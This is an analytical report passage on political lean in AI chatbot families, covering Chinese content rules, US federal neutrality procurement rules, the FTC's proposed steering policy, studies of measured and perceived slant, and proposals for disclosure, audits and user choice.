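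Meta and Google have disclosed less about their models' political positions. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it acknowledged that leading models had leaned left, blamed their training data and described the new model's lean as "comparable to Grok". This comparison alone does not show which side Llama favours, because two models can lean equally often in different directions, but The New Republic takes it as Meta advertising that Llama now leans like Musk's chatbot. Google publishes guidelines on what its Gemini app should avoid. Users can learn from an open restriction, like the one on the 2024 elections, when to expect a refusal, but not how Gemini chooses what to include when it does answer.

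### Chinese content rules

Chinese law also governs developers' choices about political answers. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the state or undermines national unity. The government's stated reasons include national security and the public interest, while critics regard the rules as censorship. The rules may explain the high refusal rates that Pan and Xu found in Chinese models.

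In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee added numerical targets. A model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. The second group includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model that refused every political question would fail. This gives developers a reason to train models to give acceptable answers on these subjects, which could produce distinctive stances as well as refusals.

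### Political neutrality in US government contracts

The main American rule applies to language models that the federal government buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which requires these models to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty, and be politically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

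Because of that exception, a partisan instruction might be acceptable under this part of the order, but only if it appears in a published system prompt. The order's general requirement that tools be neutral could still rule it out.

Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies how to apply the order. Vought directs the White House budget office, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it. For every language model they buy, agencies must request four things:

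- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- resources for users
- a way to report answers that violate the principles

An agency that needs more assurance can also ask about system prompts, content filters, bias tests and changes made to comply with another government's regulations. Bias tests appear only in this optional list, although the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts* describes the guidance as directing companies to measure and disclose political bias. The information goes to the agency that buys the model, so the public may never see it.

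Departments can set stricter terms. The contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) requires that default answers "do not promote or disadvantage any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Contractors must test for bias, including with opposing prompts where feasible, and describe their system prompts if the government asks. The department can withhold payment if a contractor fails to correct a violation.

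This clause covers more than the order's ban on intentional bias. Most model families lean left in independent tests, so a contractor could violate the clause even if nobody intended the lean. The clause also requires factual accuracy, which can conflict with neutrality towards every viewpoint. For example, a model that affirms the scientific consensus on climate change puts the sceptics' viewpoint at a disadvantage.

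The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages many federal purchases, has written its own clause. According to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, the March draft asked contractors to make commercial efforts to comply with the neutrality principles. The June draft required them to ensure compliance and dropped diversity, equity and inclusion as a named example of ideological dogma. The government could test models without warning and keep its benchmarks secret until it penalised a contractor for bias, so a company might not know in advance how the GSA measured neutrality.

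Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the June draft, including the neutrality principles (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The GSA issued the clause on 1 October without waiting for formal rulemaking. It took effect on 19 October with some of the changes industry had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Some of the earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

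Supporters argue that a government serving people of all parties should not use partisan tools, and that neutrality maintains public trust. Neutrality is a reasonable aim for a public agency, but critics object to how the administration defines bias. Brookings points out that the order's examples of ideological bias include "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", which are politically disputed concepts. The New Republic cites the Brennan Center's warning that companies will do more than a vague rule requires rather than risk breaking it.

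### Consumer protection law

Some officials have also tried to use consumer protection law, which could affect chatbots that the government does not buy. In July 2025, Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's attorney general, sent formal demand letters to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Their chatbots had ranked Trump last when asked to compare recent presidents on antisemitism, and Bailey suggested that such answers might be consumer fraud. The letters stated a legal theory and were not a court ruling.

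An obvious weakness of the theory is that a low ranking for Trump is hard to prove false, because no accepted source settles how to rank presidents on antisemitism. A company might still mislead customers if it promised objectivity while secretly instructing its model to rank him last, but the ranking alone would not show that it had given that instruction.

The Federal Trade Commission (2026) proposed a similar approach on 1 July. Under the proposal, a company that distorts its model's answers to pursue undisclosed ideological objectives could be deceiving customers who expect accuracy. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* (2026) explains that a company could avoid this by clearly and repeatedly disclosing its model's aims. The comment period ended on 31 July, and the Commission had apparently not adopted a final version by early December.

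The Commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, presents the policy as addressing the subversion of AI for ideological ends. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) object that it conflicts with the First Amendment, exceeds the Commission's authority and pressures developers. The New Republic adds that the proposal mentions xAI only once, in a footnote on how companies advertise accuracy, despite the record of changes to Grok's instructions. This is a good reason to doubt that the Commission would enforce the policy evenly, but a weaker objection to the principle, since a rule against secret ideological instructions would also have covered the February 2025 line in Grok's instructions that protected Musk and Trump.

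## Whether a signature is an undisclosed editorial stance

The line in Grok's instructions that protected Musk and Trump is an easy case, because someone wrote it, it favoured two particular people, and users had to discover it for themselves. Most leans are harder to judge, since nobody has found an instruction behind them. To show that a model family has an undisclosed editorial stance, a critic has to establish four things:

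1. The model leans consistently on disputed questions.
2. The lean results from the developer's choices.
3. It reaches readers who take the answers as neutral.
4. Nobody has told those readers about it.

A signature is not enough to establish even the lean, because a family can be recognisable by its refusals without favouring a side.

### How consistent the lean is

GPT's one-sidedness depends heavily on how researchers test it. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeats the Washington Post's test under conditions closer to ordinary use. The author first dropped the 30-word limit, then the newspaper's other instructions, and finally the questions about fringe positions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

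| Answers with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | about 80% | 38.0% |
| No word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No instructions or fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Even the instruction not to give "the essay" a title seemed to have an effect, perhaps because essays usually argue for one side, but the effect was within the margin of error.

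So the 80% figure mostly reflects the Post's set-up, but GPT still leaned left. When AI judges rated the overall direction of the answers in the bottom row, they placed 67.4% of GPT's at least somewhat left of centre, compared with 15.8% of Claude's. Only 10.5% of GPT's answers were solidly left-wing. GPT usually mentions the other side's arguments but still tends to come down mildly on the left. The gap between the two families also remained, although the test covered only one release of each.

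### Whose choice a lean is

Developers can be more or less responsible for a model's lean. The lean is intended when someone changes the model to move its answers. Brookings recounts that in July 2025 Musk apologised for Grok's "idiotic response" that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and that the answer was low fertility in the version released the next day.

A slant is foreseeable when nobody wanted it, but the developer knew about it or could easily have found out, and released the model anyway. The LessWrong post suggests several plausible but untested ways an unwanted slant could arise. Far-right abuse online often appears alongside praise for Donald Trump, so training a model to avoid bigotry may also make it avoid ordinary conservative positions. Staff who live around San Francisco may see a liberal answer as moderate.

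A slant is accidental when it comes from something nobody could have predicted, such as the random numbers used to start training. It is no longer accidental once someone has measured it and the developer leaves it in place. By mid-2025, researchers had published a lot of evidence that models give left-leaning answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic now run their own tests, so a general left lean in a 2026 release is at least foreseeable.

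Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, arguing against regulation, point out that there is no unaltered model to return to, because nobody can turn a base model into a useful assistant without deciding which answers are better. This is also a good answer to a developer who says that the lean came from the training data and that they only declined to interfere. It makes every developer responsible for some editorial choices, but it doesn't show that any developer chose a political side.

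According to Steptoe's *FTC proposes policy statement addressing AI accuracy under state AI laws*, the Federal Trade Commission's proposal concerns intentional steering, whatever the motive. It probably wouldn't cover a slant that was foreseeable but unintended, even though readers have just as much interest in knowing about one.

### Whether the evidence explains the lean

Models may lean left because the evidence supports left-leaning positions. The New Republic makes this argument about part of the lean and adds that some answers count as "woke" only because a chatbot declined to confirm a conspiracy theory. The LessWrong post says that reporting expert opinion on subjects such as tariffs, vaccines and climate change can make a model sound liberal to Americans.

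This is a good defence of factual statements, but it does not cover value judgements. People can agree on every fact about the death penalty and still disagree about whether to keep it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes two answers to that question. A model from Alibaba wrote that abolition promotes fairness, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. A Google model told to be neutral gave strong arguments for both sides. Evidence about the death penalty can't explain the difference between the two answers.

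Many answers mix factual claims with value judgments. "Tariffs raise prices" is a claim that economists can test, while "the government should abolish tariffs" also depends on how much someone values domestic industry. Deferring to experts on the first claim is also an editorial policy, but one that a developer can disclose and easily defend.

### If no model can be neutral

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because a moderate position is still a position. Silence isn't neutral either, since it favours whichever side is already stronger. Training data and human raters add their own biases, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a one-sided answer by chance. On this view, it makes little sense to accuse one developer of failing to be neutral.

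However, this argument does not justify secrecy. Fisher and colleagues themselves treat neutrality as a matter of degree, and readers may reasonably care whether 16% or 67% of a model's answers lean one way. If every model has some stance, a developer that calls its model objective has even more reason to explain which way the model leans.

They also show that developers can mean incompatible things by neutrality. A model with "uniform neutrality" gives every user the same answer, while one with "reflective neutrality" mirrors each user's views. GPT's answers on abortion moved towards whatever the user believed, so they fail the uniform standard and nearly meet the reflective one.

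Even Fisher and colleagues accept that neutrality is sometimes undesirable. If one side of a dispute relies on worse information, a model may have to repeat misinformation to treat both sides equally.

### What readers notice

The best evidence that readers can detect a lean comes from a large American study of perceived slant by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports 180,126 judgements from 10,007 people, who compared answers from different models without knowing which model had written them. They saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted, with a lean four times as strong as that of Google's. Fox Business' *AI bias leans left in most instances, study finds* reports that participants saw a slant towards the Democrats in OpenAI's o3 on 27 of the 30 topics and no slant on the other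 three. For Gemini 2.5, Entrepreneur's *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* reports no perceived slant on 21 topics, a left-leaning slant on six and a right-leaning slant on three.

This may not mean that readers doubt the answers' neutrality in everyday use, because the researchers told people to look for slant and gave them a second answer for comparison. Someone who asks a chatbot about birthright citizenship usually has no such instruction or second answer. The study did not test whether people notice a lean when nobody has mentioned it.

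A reader who doesn't notice a slant could still be influenced by it. Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, had 1,912 Americans read summaries of two events, the Seattle General Strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read text from Wikipedia, and others read a GPT-4o summary, either the default version or one that the researchers had deliberately given a liberal or conservative framing. The AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, which the researchers scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

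| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | +0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | +0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones. If opinions are normally distributed, there is about a 54% chance that someone who read a default summary would be more liberal than someone who read Wikipedia.

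The default effect was statistically significant overall but not among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately, so it is fragile as well as small. The researchers said it could compound for people who use chatbots often (AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*), but the experiment did not test repeated use. It also used only two events and one model, which is now old. It included no Claude, Gemini or Grok summaries for comparison, so the results can't show whether summaries from different model families affect readers differently.

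Wikipedia is not a perfectly neutral baseline either. In *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026), four AI models judged biographies of politicians and rated Wikipedia as favouring socially liberal ones. If Wikipedia's history articles have a similar slant, the comparison could understate GPT-4o's slant.

### What readers expect

Hall and his colleagues estimate that one in five Americans already asks ChatGPT about politics, according to *AI’s Political Architecture*. There is much less evidence about what those people assume about its neutrality. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *‘Who should I vote for?’* (2026) describes voters who used chatbots as nonpartisan researchers, including a Californian who compared Claude to a political expert taking notes over coffee. But several of them had asked for candidates who shared their values. They relied on the chatbot to describe the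 candidates fairly but did not expect a neutral recommendation.

The Federal Trade Commission argues that consumers reasonably expect AI answers to be free of hidden ideological aims. Public Knowledge and the other groups object that the Commission cites no survey to support this. Sayyed (2026) adds that the Commission's own standard for implied claims requires outside evidence of how consumers understand them. The Commission does cite a figure that people accept AI answers without checking them more than 90% of the time, which The New Republic traces to Anthropic's research on its own users. People may skip checking because they are busy or don't much care, so the figure is weak evidence that they think the answers are neutral.

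A better test would show people ordinary answers without mentioning slant, then ask whether they thought the writer favored a side. Until someone runs such a test, reader expectations remain the least certain part of the argument.

### What developers have told them

Publishing a rule that a model should be objective does not disclose which way the model leans when it falls short, though developers can point out that it does disclose their aims. OpenAI researchers said that the public probably perceives more bias than their tests find, and that publishing the company's rules for model behaviour is part of their response (Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025)). Readers who trust a published rule of objectivity may be less likely to look for a lean.

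The notice at the bottom of the chat window has a similar gap. Harrison notes that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini warn users that the AI can make mistakes. The warning helps with wrong dates and invented sources, but a summary can be accurate and still slanted, as GPT-4o's were. The companies' advertising doesn't indicate a political direction either. xAI calls Grok "truth-seeking", and Anthropic describes Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure".

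Ceren Budak, who studies digital platforms at the University of Michigan, wants companies to be clear about their current value systems so that people know what they are using (Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*).

### GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen

The case that GPT's signature is an undisclosed editorial stance is fairly strong but incomplete. GPT leans mildly left in ordinary answers and strongly towards Democrats when a prompt makes it choose a candidate. Nobody has found an instruction to favour the left, so the lean is most likely a foreseeable slant that OpenAI has left in place. OpenAI publishes a score for the amount of bias but not its direction, so it hasn't told readers about the lean. The case still lacks good evidence that readers assume GPT has no lean.

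Gemini's consistent policy of giving both sides has little political direction and is visible in its answers, so it is a poor example of a hidden stance. It still has drawbacks. In February 2024, Gemini would not say whether Hitler or Musk's tweets had harmed society more, an error that Google quickly fixed. Hall also warns that a neutral tone can favour the status quo. Unexplained refusals are harder to defend. According to Spencer Fane (2026), the Commission's examples of hidden steering include avoiding politically sensitive topics without telling users. Gemini also leaned about as far left as GPT in role-plays that required a commitment, so someone who asks it to make a decision may encounter a lean that its explanations did not show.

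Grok is the clearest example of intended slant. xAI blamed an employee for the instruction about Musk and Trump, but the company is still responsible for what its employees tell Grok to do. It has since become more open about Grok's direction by advertising it as "non-woke", so a conservative answer should no longer surprise anyone who has seen the advertising. But Grok also writes Grokipedia, an encyclopedia meant partly as an unbiased alternative to Wikipedia. Vlahos and colleagues compared 1,394 pairs of articles on members of government, and all four AI judges, including Grok, rated Grokipedia as less neutral. Grokipedia particularly favoured politicians on the economic right.

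Qwen's position on Taiwan is consistent, and its preference for China in conflicts between countries appeared during post-training. Alibaba may have chosen this stance itself, or may only have followed Chinese content rules. Those rules are public, so a reader who knows that Qwen is Chinese can guess the reason for its answers. However, other companies can build products on Qwen, and their customers may not know which model they are using. Readers can also infer little about Qwen's answers on other subjects from its developer's country. For instance, Americans saw the Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty as left-leaning.

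### Newspapers and search engines

In 1870, almost 90% of the urban American dailies that covered politics disclosed their editorial stance by advertising their link to a party, according to research cited in *AI's Political Architecture*. A chatbot with a lean differs from those newspapers mainly in how much readers know about its stance.

| | Newspaper | Search engine | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
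| Who edits? | Editors, who can review each article | Engineers, who design the ranking of other people's pages | Developers and operators, who shape answers they never see |
| Who is answerable? | The publisher and often a named writer | Mainly each site for its content, and the company for the ranking | Still being fought over in court |
| What is labelled? | Usually opinion pieces and advertisements | Usually advertisements and the source of each result | Possible mistakes, and sometimes sources |

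Hall argues that AI companies are closer to authors than to curators because their models write the text. This makes a newspaper a better comparison than a search engine, at least when a chatbot answers from its training. When a chatbot summarises web pages, it acts partly as an author and partly as a curator.

Replacing a crowd of editors with one language model also removes a safeguard against bias. Wikipedia articles with more revisions by people show less bias, according to research cited in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026). The paper compares Wikipedia's and Grokipedia's sentences about an Ohio abortion law that Governor Mike DeWine signed in 2019. A classifier put the probability that the writer supports conservatives at almost zero for Wikipedia's sentence and almost one for Grokipedia's.

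Still, readers who switch from newspapers to chatbots won't always get more slant. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) reports that AI summaries were more neutral than the original for 45% of left-leaning articles in right-leaning outlets and 41% of those in centrist outlets. But articles critical of Republicans were less likely to get a neutral summary than articles critical of Democrats.

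The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers. Its examples involve physical harm, such as harm from bad medical advice, so they may not establish who is responsible for a political slant.

### Whether output is the company's expression

American courts have not decided whether a chatbot's answers count as its developer's speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court held that social media platforms express themselves when they choose which posts to show and how. Public Knowledge and the other groups argue that developers make similar choices when they train a model. But in a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a human has made an expressive choice if a platform leaves the decision to a language model. *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under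 the First Amendment?* explains that a federal judge in Florida drew on her opinion in May 2025, in a case about a teenager's suicide.

That judge, Anne Conway, was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive it (*The Listener’s First Amendment*). The case settled before the court gave a final answer. Lyons (2026) argues in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* that many outputs are protected speech. Columbia Journalism Review reports that courts have not yet given definitive guidance.

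A company that defends its model's answers as its own expression will find it harder to deny responsibility for a lean in them. It can avoid this problem by relying on its users' right to receive information, which doesn't require it to say whose views the answers express. A legal ruling would not settle whether a model family has an editorial stance, because a company's own speech need not lean consistently in one direction.

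### Disclosure, audits and choice

Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would break down a model's leanings on economic, social and other issues and list likely sources of bias, with separate labels for different countries and languages. This is better than a single score, because a family like Grok differs from the others on particular subjects. But GPT-5.5's label could show that 80% of its answers give only left-leaning arguments, or 16%, depending on both the instructions and the questions chosen for the test, so a label should use ordinary requests and state exactly what they were.

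Publishing system prompts is simpler, and Public Knowledge and the other groups report that 89% of participants in a 2026 study supported some degree of it. Publishing them would reveal an instruction like the one about Musk and Trump, but not a lean the model acquired in training.

Disclosure may also leave much of the influence in place. In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans gave their opinions before and after talking with a liberal, conservative or neutral model. Fisher and colleagues cite this research as evidence that models can sway people who know about the bias. Labels would help readers make a more informed choice of source, but developers would still have a reason to reduce the lean.

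Outside audits address a different weakness, which is that companies currently grade themselves. Hall, who advises Meta on unrelated matters, objects that OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models as judges, and that AI judgements of slant often differ from people's. He would rather ask the public but concedes that large surveys are too expensive to repeat regularly. He also acknowledges that an accurate answer can look slanted to the public. Auditors would therefore have to check accuracy separately, or developers could improve their ratings by hedging on settled facts.

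Another option is to let users choose a model's viewpoint. Hall likes that no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone, but worries that people would hear only what they already believe. It is not clear how many users would want a partisan model. In Hall's research, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher, whereas Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which people preferred models that reinforced their views. Choice also requires real alternatives, which are scarce while most families lean the same way. The developer would still set the default, which many users would probably never change.
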